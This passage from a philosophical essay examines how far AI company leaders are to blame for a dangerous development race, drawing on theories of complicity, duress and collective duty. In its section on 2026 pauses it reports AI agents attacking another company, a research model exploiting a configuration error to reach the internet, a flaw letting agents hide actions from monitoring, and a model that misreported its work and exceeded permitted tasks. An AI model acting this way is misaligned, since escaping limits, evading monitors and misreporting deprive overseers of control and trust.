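Jensen (2017), in *Are Individual Citizens Morally Responsible for Policy Outcomes?*, finds Kutz's conditions for joint action too demanding. He proposes that people can belong to the same harmful project even if their motives are clearly adversarial. Roughly, a person is a member if her act helps to constitute or sustain the project and she could reasonably expect to be among those who bring about its outcome. He developed this idea for voters, but each leading AI company also helps to sustain the race by giving the others a reason to hurry. His account might cover the companies too, but only if we treat the race as a project that none of them set out to join. The more loosely we use "project", the closer calling a company a member comes to saying only that it contributes to the danger.

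A simpler way to hold rivals responsible for one another is to ask whether each knowingly contributes to what the others do. If one of the ferry drivers knows that the other will speed up whenever he does, then by speeding up he knowingly contributes to her dangerous driving as well as driving dangerously himself. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that there are many ways of being mixed up in other people's wrongdoing and that some are worse than others. They think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make a person complicit, even if he does not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join him in a common act.

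A leader who knows that an early release will cause his rivals to cut back their own testing is therefore complicit in their recklessness, even if he wishes they were more careful. They may be complicit in his for the same reason. Complicity of this kind depends on how the rivals would react. Birch's two rivals would act the same way whatever its leader did, so he contributes nothing to their wrongdoing and is responsible only for what his own company does.

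Rival companies can also do particular things together. If two of them jointly lobbied against a safety law, their leaders would be acting on overlapping participatory intentions. Under Kutz's principle, each leader would be accountable for the whole campaign, including the part the other company paid for.

### Harms without a common plan

Pollution is a harder case for Kutz because motorists have no joint project. Someone who drives to work isn't trying to do her part in warming the planet. Kutz treats such cases separately, as unstructured collective harms, and asks whether there can be complicity without participation.

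*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives the example of the Washington Beltway, a busy ring road where everybody drives too fast and at least one person dies every day. An average driver's presence doesn't make the road more dangerous. If he slowed down while everyone else kept speeding, he might make it slightly more dangerous. AI leaders say something similar about holding back alone, but unlike the drivers, they can talk to each other directly.

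Kutz's theory doesn't cover Petersson's cod fishermen, because they have no common plan. If only people who make a difference can be causes, then nobody is to blame for the collapse of the cod stock. Avoiding this result requires another ground for blame. The fishermen might be to blame for contributing in a way that doesn't depend on making a difference, or for knowingly taking part, as Lawson proposes. Kutz himself observes that people are often held responsible for who they are and the attitudes they express, as well as for the harm they cause. A fisherman who knows that the stock is collapsing and doesn't care shows something bad about himself, whatever effect his nets have.

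An AI company leader who believes that his own company's system could cause a catastrophe by itself can be to blame for that risk even if he and his rivals have nothing in common. His case differs from overfishing, where one trawler could never wipe out the cod.

### Executives, researchers, investors and users

Building advanced AI also involves many people who do not run companies. Lepora and Goodin provide a way to compare them. According to Lepora and Goodin, how blameworthy an act of complicity is depends on four things:

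- how bad the main wrong is
- how far the helper is responsible for his own contributing act
- how much that act contributed to the wrong, or might have
- how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose

The second of these depends partly on what the helper knew. The resulting blame is "pro tanto", meaning that a good enough reason for helping could outweigh it. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, a contribution counts for more if it is causally close to the harm, and it also matters whether the person can reverse it. The summary also distinguishes people who make the plan from people who take it from others. The second group may adopt the plan eagerly, accept it or merely comply.

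If a company is imposing a serious and unjustified risk on everybody, the wrong is equally grave for all the people in this table, so they differ only in the other respects.

| | Knowledge | Contribution | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Has heard the warnings and can ask for any test result | Sets the plan and approves releases | Usually helped to write the plan |
| Researcher | May understand the technical dangers best | Ranges from slight to decisive | Ranges from eager to reluctant |
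| Investor | Has probably heard the public warnings | Large for a major backer, tiny for a small shareholder | Wants the company to grow |
| Paying user | Often knows little | One payment among millions | Wants a useful product |

The chief executive is the most to blame in nearly every respect. His approval may also be the last step before a release, and if the system then escaped human control, he could not undo the release. He is arguably one of the people who commit the wrong rather than an accomplice to it.

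Researchers vary more than any other group. One who discovers a method that lets companies build dangerous systems a year sooner may contribute more than most executives, and cannot undo that contribution by resigning. Another may do routine work that a new employee could learn within a week. Safety researchers may reduce the danger, but they may also make customers and governments more willing to trust a company that doesn't deserve it. A researcher who stays only because she needs the salary shares less of the purpose than one who joined to win the race, though she may contribute just as much.

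An investor who provides several billion dollars for computers is close to the centre of the project, especially if he also has a seat on the board. Someone who buys a few shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* says that a person who chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem even if he had no reason to know about it. That seems harsh. Under Lepora and Goodin's approach, an investor who could not have known would have little or nothing to answer for. But ignorance is a weak excuse for people who invest in a leading AI company, because its chief executive may have warned them in public.

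A paying user is further removed. She buys something from the company but isn't doing her part in its plans, just as the grocer who sold you cheese for a picnic isn't one of the people holding it. Her contribution is also tiny compared with the company's income, though it may not be tiny in absolute terms. Suppose she pays $240 a year to a company that takes in $24 billion. She then provides one hundred-millionth of its income. If the company's work causes 8 million expected deaths, as in the earlier example of a 0.1-point rise in the risk, her proportional share would be 0.08 deaths, or about one death for every 12 or 13 users. If the company adds only one in a million to the risk, her share is a thousand times smaller.

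These figures are based on the assumption that the danger rises in proportion to the company's income, which is doubtful. A company that can raise billions from investors is unlikely to change its plans because one user cancels, so there is plenty of the slack that Budolfson describes. A user who knows about the danger may still have some reason to cancel, particularly if a safer product would do just as well. But she is far less to blame than the people who decide what the company builds.

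### Many hands

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for it. In an AI company, a researcher may see a worrying test result but have no say over the release date. The executive who sets the date may never see the result, and the investors who want an early launch may not know the test took place. If harm follows, each can truthfully say that they lacked either the knowledge or the power to prevent it.

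Under Kutz's principle, they can't use the size of the organisation as an excuse, because each is accountable for the joint project, not only a fragment of it. But the principle doesn't settle how to treat someone who honestly didn't know. A junior engineer may have had no way to learn about the worrying test, and it would be unfair to blame her as if she had seen it.

The chief executive can't say the same, because he has more control than anyone over who knows what. He can insist on seeing the results before he sets a release date, and he can give the safety team the power to delay it. If he prefers not to hear bad news, or organises the company so that it never reaches him, he is to blame for his ignorance.

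## Whether being trapped excuses a leader

Even if a leader's part in the race is wrong, because no argument about rivals or benefits justifies the risk, he may deserve less blame than someone who did the same thing under no pressure. He might plead that competition forced him, that it is unfair to make him alone sacrifice for everyone's safety, or that his board would replace him if he tried to stop. How good these excuses are depends partly on how he got into the trap and whether he could have got out.

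### Competition and duress

The law of duress gives some idea of what kind of pressure can excuse a serious wrong. The Model Penal Code, a model criminal law that has influenced many American states, sets out the defence in section 2.09, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints. It applies if:

- someone used unlawful force, or threatened to use it, against the defendant or another person
- this coerced the defendant into doing what he did
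- a person of reasonable firmness in his situation could not have resisted

A bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun to her head has a defence of duress. A man who joined an armed gang for the money, and whose partners later force him at gunpoint to drive the getaway car, probably doesn't. He loses the defence if he recklessly put himself where such coercion was likely, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he was only negligent, meaning he should have seen the danger but didn't, he loses it only for offences that require only negligence. Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-231 Duress* adopts the same rules almost word for word.

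*§ 23.08. Model Penal Code*, a textbook section on the Code, quotes the official commentary on why the duress defence exists. According to the commentary, it is hypocritical to hold people to a standard that judges would not claim they could meet themselves. But the commentary also says that threats to property or reputation are not powerful enough to coerce a person of reasonable firmness. A leader who fears losing customers, investors or his place in history therefore has no duress defence under the Code. His rivals also aren't using unlawful force, because releasing a better product is ordinary competition.

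The gunman also wants the clerk to open the safe, and she can hope that he will leave her alone if she does, whereas an AI leader's rivals would rather he stopped. He is more like someone under pressure from circumstances, which the Code's duress defence doesn't cover. In the textbook's example, a driver on a narrow mountain road comes upon a man lying across it. She can plead duress if someone forces her to run him over, but not if her brakes fail and she runs him over because the only alternative is to go off the cliff. The textbook calls this an anomaly, and it does seem odd to treat the two cases so differently when the driver is trying to save her own life in both.

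A leader might say that his life is at stake, not just his property, since a careless rival's system could kill him and his family along with everyone else. But while the driver with no brakes saves herself by running the man over, a leader who builds a dangerous system protects himself only if it makes the rival's system less likely to kill him. If he says it does, he is making the lesser-evil claim, and he needs evidence for it, which fear alone doesn't provide.

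Courts have been especially reluctant to let duress excuse killing. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department, the common law doesn't allow the defence for murder or attempted murder, although an official committee found no principled reason for the exception and Australia's federal government accepted its advice. Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 17-A, §103-A. Duress* denies the defence to anyone who kills intentionally or knowingly, while the Model Penal Code allows it even in a murder trial. An AI leader doesn't intend to kill anyone, so Maine's exclusion for homicide would not apply to him, although its separate bar for people who recklessly put themselves in the situation might. Still, the courts' reluctance reflects the reasonable idea that people should be willing to bear more when the harm they would otherwise do is greater. Someone who falsifies an expense claim because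 her manager threatens to sack her will get much more sympathy than someone who certifies faulty brakes on a school bus for the same reason.

Moral blame need not stop exactly where the criminal law does. Losing a job can be a disaster for a junior engineer with debts and a family, so it seems fair to blame her less for staying. It is much harder to say this about a chief executive who would still be rich if he left. Many people in the industry also stay because of what they hope to gain. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. When asked how he could keep helping to build it, he said that in the meantime he got to have "a nice house and car".

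The essay concludes that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints. This is probably true, but a judge who takes a bribe can't excuse himself by pointing out how large it was. Some people also resist. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. His exit makes it harder to claim that the money was irresistible, though it doesn't prove that a chief executive could easily give up a whole company.

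### Is it unfair to make one company pay?

A leader who pleads unfair burden says that no one can reasonably ask him to ruin his company while his rivals take its customers. He can make this plea even if no one has threatened him. Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that reason gives everyone rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals, but that someone who followed these rules where no one else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own certain ruin.

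Hobbes held that the rules always bind a person in conscience, even when other people break them, so he must want everyone to follow them. They bind him in action only when he has enough security that others will follow them too. Someone who has that security and still breaks the rules is, for Hobbes, seeking war. Someone who lacks it still owes "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", which resembles Pinkert's requirement that people be ready to do their part. A leader who uses Hobbes's excuse must therefore sincerely try to get the assurance he says he lacks.

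It is less clear that the argument fits AI companies at all. Hobbes was describing people with no government over them, who each have a right to everything and can do nothing unjust. In that condition, a leader could do what he liked to third parties as well as rivals. But the leading American companies are all subject to a government that can punish them for harming each other or the public. Hobbes held that once such a power exists, the fear of being the first to keep an agreement is no longer reasonable. American and Chinese companies are closer to the condition he described, because no common authority rules them both. He thought kingdoms armed against their neighbours much as families did before there were states.

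Even there, "prey" is a strong word for a company that loses its lead. Hobbes was worried about death and ruin, and a chief executive whose rival overtakes him still has his life and his home. Hobbes also based the whole argument on self-preservation. He said that a lucky outcome doesn't make it reasonable to do something that foreseeably tends to one's own destruction. That principle is a problem for a leader who believes that his own work might kill everyone, himself included.

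Most of the people at risk are also not the leader's competitors. A nurse in Peru who has never used a chatbot is no danger to any AI company. If my neighbour might rob me, I may have a good reason to buy a strong lock, but I have no right to burn down the house between us so that I can see him coming. The leader can fairly complain about rivals who would profit from his restraint, but that doesn't entitle him to endanger people who have done nothing to him.

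In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy made a different fairness argument, that a person's duty to help others should not become more demanding because other people fail to do their share. If ten people could end a famine by giving $100 each, and nine refuse, the tenth still owes only $100. She would do a very good thing by giving $1,000, but no one can demand it of her.

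Murphy's principle is about doing good, whereas a leader who holds back is refraining from endangering people. Other people's failure to do their part affects these two duties very differently. A factory owner can't justify pouring poison into a river by pointing out that his rivals do it too. If he buys a filter and they don't, he may go out of business. That would be unfair to him, but the people downstream still have a right not to drink poison.

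Even if we let the leader use Murphy's principle, it would only limit what he has to give up, not reduce it to nothing. Suppose every leading company would lose $2 billion if all of them slowed down for six months, while a company that slowed down alone for that long would lose $20 billion. The leader could then say that no one can ask him to lose more than $2 billion. If the loss from slowing down alone builds up evenly, $2 billion would still cover a slowdown of about two and a half weeks, and he has no excuse for refusing that. A leader who does less because he can't be expected to do everything is using fairness to avoid doing his own share.

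### If the board would replace him

A leader might say instead that he can't stop his company, because the board or the investors would replace him with someone who would carry on. If this is true, it is a good excuse for not stopping the company, since it makes little sense to blame someone for failing to do what he couldn't do. But he can still resign, so the excuse doesn't explain why he stays.

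It may also be less true than it sounds. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A famous leader can evidently have more power than his board. Altman wasn't trying to stop anything, though, and the staff might not have backed a leader who was. Three years later, they might be more willing to. According to an Axios report, republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones altogether.

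Hassabis probably has a stronger claim than Altman, Amodei or Musk that he could not stop his company, because Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger one. The other three helped to found their companies and had some say over whose money they took and what power came with it. If a founder gives investors the power to remove him, knowing that he might one day need to stop, his inability to do so is partly his own choice.

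A leader who really can't stop the company may have to do more than resign. Suppose a ferry captain's employer orders him to sail with a hole in the hull. If he refuses and walks away, the company will find another captain. He isn't to blame for the voyage, but he is to blame for his silence if he leaves without telling the passengers about the hole. If he made the hole himself, he should do much more than tell them.

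A leader who resigns is in a similar position. He no longer adds to the danger, but his company keeps the systems he built, the staff he hired and the money he raised. He still owes the public at least an honest account of why he left, as far as he can give one without making the danger worse. He may also have a duty to make up for his part in the race, for example by using his shares to vote for restraint or putting the money he made from it into safety research.

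A leader may do better to make the board dismiss him than to resign quietly. If he refuses to approve a release and says why, the directors have to overrule him openly and take responsibility for the decision, whereas they can describe a quiet resignation as a change of management. A leader who fears that his successor would be worse might have reason to stay and keep refusing for as long as he can. But if he stays and approves whatever the board wants, the board has no need to replace him, and his presence changes very little.

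Coxon was a researcher with no power to stop anything, yet his posts about why he left drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim. Within a week, the heads of several leading companies were saying that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that this agreement came after his resignation, but that doesn't prove he caused it. Still, if one researcher's exit could get that much attention, Glover's point about the influence of a prominent refusal surely holds for a chief executive.

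### Traps that the founders helped to build

The gang member in the getaway car can't plead duress because he chose to join the gang. AI leaders may be unable to plead it for a similar reason, since most of them helped start the companies that now put pressure on one another. Häggström, relying on a history by Connor Leahy and colleagues, traces the race to a series of founders who distrusted whoever was ahead. DeepMind came first, aiming to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. The founders of OpenAI had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI.

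Häggström warns that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. His warning applies both to this history and to the macho confidence he sees at the companies, a belief that they can solve the safety problems in time. Jealousy may explain why a man attacked his wife's lover, and we may even understand how he felt, but he could have walked away. To excuse someone, we would have to show that whatever explains the act also left them without a fair chance to act well.

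Some founders don't sound coerced when they describe their choice. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes Musk on why he entered the race after years of warning about AI. He said in 2025 that he had come to think it was happening with or without him, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant." He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. By his own account, then, he could have stayed out but preferred to take part.

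The founders could reply that they didn't foresee the race, or that it had already begun when they joined. Either can be a good excuse, but it is hard for any one founder to use both.

- DeepMind's founders, who began in 2010, can say with some justice that nobody could have predicted today's race. But they didn't join a race, because there were no serious competitors yet.
- OpenAI's founders had one main rival in 2015, so their arrival did much to create the race. Shortly before he helped to found the company, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The founders were already worried about what DeepMind might do, and it should not have surprised them if other people came to worry about OpenAI.
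- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival in 2021. They had seen from the inside how one company's progress puts pressure on others.
- Musk started xAI in 2023, when the race was plain to see. In March that year he had signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause and warned, as Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, of an "out-of-control race".

An earlier founder can more easily say that he didn't know about the danger, while a later one can more easily say that the race would have happened without him. OpenAI's founders are in the weakest position to make either claim, because they knew about the danger and their company made a large difference to the race. If Anyone Builds It says that its authors spoke beforehand to many of the people who now run the leading companies, and that almost all of them had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. The book is hardly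 a neutral source, but Altman's own words support its account in his case.

A founder could also admit that he foresaw the race but deny that he was reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless only if the risk they disregard is unjustifiable. If starting a careful company was the best way to keep out a careless one, the risk was justified. The bar on self-made duress therefore applies to founders who foresaw the race only if they had no good reason to think that a new competitor would make things safer.

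A founder who was reckless then may still be right to carry on now. Suppose a camper carelessly leaves a fire burning, it spreads towards a village, and he saves the village by burning down a farmer's barn to make a firebreak. Under section 3.02 of the Code, on choosing the lesser of two evils, his earlier recklessness removes his justification only for offences that require no more than recklessness. He therefore has a defence to a charge of deliberately destroying the barn, but not to one of recklessly putting the farmer's property in danger. The same limit applies if he was careless in judging whether he needed to burn the barn.

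This seems a sensible way to treat founders. If staying in the race really is the lesser evil today, a leader may be right to stay, whatever he did in 2015 or 2023. He can still be to blame for helping to start a race that left him no better choice. If he was careless in judging that he needed to stay, because staying suited him, he is to blame for that too.

Leaders also keep making choices that make the trap harder or easier to escape. A company that sells shares to the public takes on thousands of new investors who expect it to grow. Anthropic did this on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI had said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Selling shares may have been reasonable for Anthropic, which needs a lot of money.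 But if Amodei later says that shareholders won't let him stop, it will be fair to point out that he chose to take them on.

### How closed the trap was in 2026

Huamani and Chan write that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the desire for profit and resistance from President Trump stand in the way. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back, which gives some evidence of how much these obstacles prevent.

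In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change because of the race, which supports the view that the competitive pressure is real.

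Hobbes held that fear of the other side can cancel an agreement only if the fear arises from something new, because whatever did not prevent a man from promising should not prevent him from performing. Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it published the first version of its policy in September 2023, so by this test their existence alone would not excuse breaking the promise. Anthropic could reply that the race had since become much fiercer, which would be a new fact. But it had made its promise to the public, not to its rivals, and the public had done nothing to release it.

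OpenAI held back three times in the following months. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

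OpenAI used the time to set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. But it also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

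Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The company lost a new product shortly before its annual developer conference, but it had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, only a few weeks earlier. Shelving the release kept the model from the public, but OpenAI may have kept using it or working on its successors.

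On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

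| | What stopped | For how long | Known cost | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Nothing; the company dropped a promise to pause | – | None | – |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | No figure published | Not known |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | No figure published | No matching pause reported |
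| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned public release | No new date given | A missed October launch | No matching decision reported |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | None visible in its share price | OpenAI made proposals, with no matching delay reported |

Leaders can no longer say that competition makes any pause impossible, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work for at least a week and stayed in business. But most of these cases are weak tests of whether competition traps leaders, since stopping may have been in the company's own interest. A carmaker may recall a model with bad brakes because continuing to sell it would cost more. Similarly, OpenAI had escaped agents and an unreliable model to deal with, and carrying on might have hurt it more than stopping did.

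Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether investors punish companies that slow down, because no incident forced it. Its shares rose 16% on the day, to $106.45, according to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay. Investors may also have expected the delay to be short. If it lasts beyond January, its effects could appear in the second half of 2027. But the share price doesn't support the idea that investors would revolt against a chief executive who slowed down for six weeks.

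Some investors may even prefer a slowdown. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that it suits the companies because each more capable model costs so much more than the last, and investors can see a clearer path to profit if less money goes into the race. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, but his company sells the equipment used in the race. If Albergotti is right, leaders have been exaggerating how much restraint would hurt them, and the plea of unfair burden is weaker than it looks. A pause would also be weaker evidence of a leader's character.

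Competition law may keep AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, since the authorities might treat such an agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A leader who stays out of an agreement for this reason has a fair excuse. But it doesn't excuse his own company's pace, since no cartel law forbids a company to slow down by itself.

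How far being trapped excuses a leader depends on what he has failed to do. He may have a partial excuse for not closing his company. No company has yet stopped for long enough to show what would happen, and he can reasonably fear enormous losses and that rivals would take its place. He has almost no excuse for refusing to delay by a few weeks, since others have done so. Such delays may be worth a lot. In the invented example where delaying dangerous systems by one day saves about 220,000 lives in expectation, a six-week delay would save about nine million, provided that it held back the whole race and not just one company.

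Anthropic's delay also weakens its excuse for dropping its pledge. It gave up the promise to pause because of its competitors, but nine months later it found that it could put off its most important project without being ruined. A pledge to pause is meant for times when stopping would hurt the company, because a company doesn't need a promise to make it stop when stopping is easy. So it would be a weak reply that the company could withstand a delay in November, while the old pledge might have required one at a much worse time.

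## What warnings and calls for a joint slowdown do to a leader's blame

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what could go wrong. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

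His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said he was asking companies only to take enough time to make their models safe, not to halt training. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

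### Does speaking up make a leader more to blame?

A public warning proves that a leader knows about the danger, so if he keeps taking an unjustified risk, he is reckless, not just careless.

A leader who keeps building AI that he believes could cause a catastrophe is reckless whether or not he says so. Suppose two leaders think their systems might kill millions of people, and both keep building them. One says so in public, and the other tells everyone that his products are safe. The second is just as much to blame for the risk, and he is also deceiving the people he endangers. A warning makes blame easier to prove, but it doesn't add to it. Blaming the first leader more because he spoke would give others a reason to keep quiet.

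Some critics think the leaders don't believe their own warnings and issue them to advertise their products or in the hope of rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei also discussed the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

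This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere. It also shows that he foresaw the race four years before he helped start another competitor, which makes it harder for him to plead ignorance. He can answer that he tried to get the companies to cooperate first. Alexander reports that Amodei led the faction at OpenAI that cared most about safety, and that it usually lost.

A warning can lessen a leader's blame if it reduces the danger. Voters and governments may act on it, and rivals may learn that he would welcome a joint slowdown. He can't stop the other companies, but he has some control over the speed of his own. A warning doesn't excuse him from using that control, just as sounding the horn doesn't excuse a driver from braking if his brakes work.

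Warnings can also make things worse. A leader who says his product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it is very powerful and rivals that they need to hurry. Alexander thinks that giving warnings for this purpose would be an incredibly stupid plot, and he is probably right, but a warning can have these effects even if nobody intends them. A leader who warns the public while raising money to build faster should therefore ask whether the warning or the fundraising affects the race more.

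### Racing while asking others to slow down

Anthropic keeps releasing more powerful models, but that does not show that the slowdown Amodei demands is a bad idea. His demand is correct or mistaken whatever his company does, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking kills.

Hypocrisy matters more when a person blames others. In a 2006 paper about who may condemn terrorists, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to silence a critic without denying that he is right. You can reply that he does the same thing, or that he helped cause what he condemns. If Amodei blamed Altman for racing, Altman could give both replies, because Anthropic races too and its models give OpenAI a reason to hurry.

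An AI leader who races today can support a limit on all companies without being a hypocrite, provided he is ready to obey it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about ice-hockey players in the same position, who went without helmets because the others did but would have welcomed a rule that made everybody wear one. But a hockey player without a helmet mostly risks his own head, while an AI leader puts other people at risk as he waits for the rule. If he is doing wrong, it is by exposing them to that danger, which his consistency does not justify.

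A leader would be a hypocrite if he wanted others to accept limits that he would refuse. Amodei is most open to this charge on China. He says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice America's lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to Alberto, Chinese President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei can reply that an authoritarian lead would be more dangerous. If so, he has a reason to treat the two sides differently, but this is the lesser-evil claim again, and he needs evidence for it. Treating them differently also makes an agreement harder to reach, because China gains less from joint restraint if the terms keep it in second place.

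Coxon left Anthropic in protest, so nobody can accuse him of racing while he asks others to stop. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Alberto thinks that the resignation made worries about AI safety mainstream, and that it doesn't matter whether someone had organised a campaign around it. The money Coxon gave up makes him easier to believe than a chief executive who is about to sell shares to the public, but it doesn't make his view of the danger more accurate. He also gave up whatever influence he had over what Anthropic builds, while Amodei kept his and has to answer for how he uses it.

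### The duty to organise

Suppose three strangers on a beach see a swimmer drowning. There is a boat, but it takes three people to launch it. Each could truthfully say he can't move it alone, but it would be absurd for all three to stand there saying so. One should call to the others, and they should all take hold of the boat.

Vuko Andrić's paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection compares several accounts of what people owe in cases like this. Stephanie Collins holds that they should take steps to form a group that can make and act on decisions. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks they should reason as a group. Each should work out what it would be best for all of them to do and then do his part, rather than asking what he can achieve given what the others are doing.

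Andrić raises a problem for accounts of this kind. If the group's duty comes from its members' duties, we can't use the group's duty to explain theirs. It also isn't obvious why anyone should help to create a group that will then have a duty. Making a promise would give me a duty to keep it, but that is no reason to make the promise. On the beach, though, the swimmer's life is reason enough to organise, whatever duties the group may have. Likewise, the lives that AI puts at risk are reason enough for a leader who believes his own warnings to organise.

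The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, applies Collins's idea to harms such as climate change, which arise when many people act without a common plan. She thinks people should work toward a government or another body that can prevent the harm. A government can divide the burdens fairly, make people comply, and choose one rule when several would work. People who trust others to obey also have less reason to fear that their own sacrifice will be wasted.

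This duty fits AI leaders well. Collins gives it to people who can solve the problem together, and Kahn mainly to those who would otherwise contribute to the harm. The heads of the leading companies fit both descriptions. They can also coordinate more easily than the extremely large groups Kahn writes about, because a handful of chief executives can call one another, although competition law may limit what they can agree to.

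Kahn describes a duty to act responsively, by adjusting what one does to what others do. A leader doesn't breach this duty just because others refuse to cooperate. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It would be unfair to blame Amodei for that. But a leader whose proposal fails should try another route, such as Congress, the states or an agreement between companies.

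A leader should also start early, because institutions take years to build. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei did call for regulation in Senate testimony that year.

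### Restraint in the meantime

A leader can't always put off restraint until there is a law. Kahn holds that if serious harm is imminent and a collective solution would come too late, people should also hold back from acts that help to cause it, as long as enough restraint could still prevent it. The danger may be that close by Amodei's own account. He expects AI agents to be capable of enormous damage within a year, and The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time". If he is right on both points, and enough restraint could still prevent the harm, Kahn's argument implies that Anthropic must hold back before any law exists.

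One of Kahn's examples shows why restraint can't be left to a few. Twenty people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but all three together, in any amount, produce a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's rule about the smallest group, only the 20 who release A do wrong. She objects that this is unfair to them, and that the six will die if even one of the 20 ignores the rule.

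Suppose each person has a 95% chance of obeying a rule, independently of the others. If the rule binds only the 20, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the rule binds all 90, the gas doesn't form as long as everyone in at least one of the three groups obeys, which has about a 56% chance of happening. Advanced AI also needs several things at once, including chips, researchers and money, so a rule that bound only the chip makers would be fragile in the same way.

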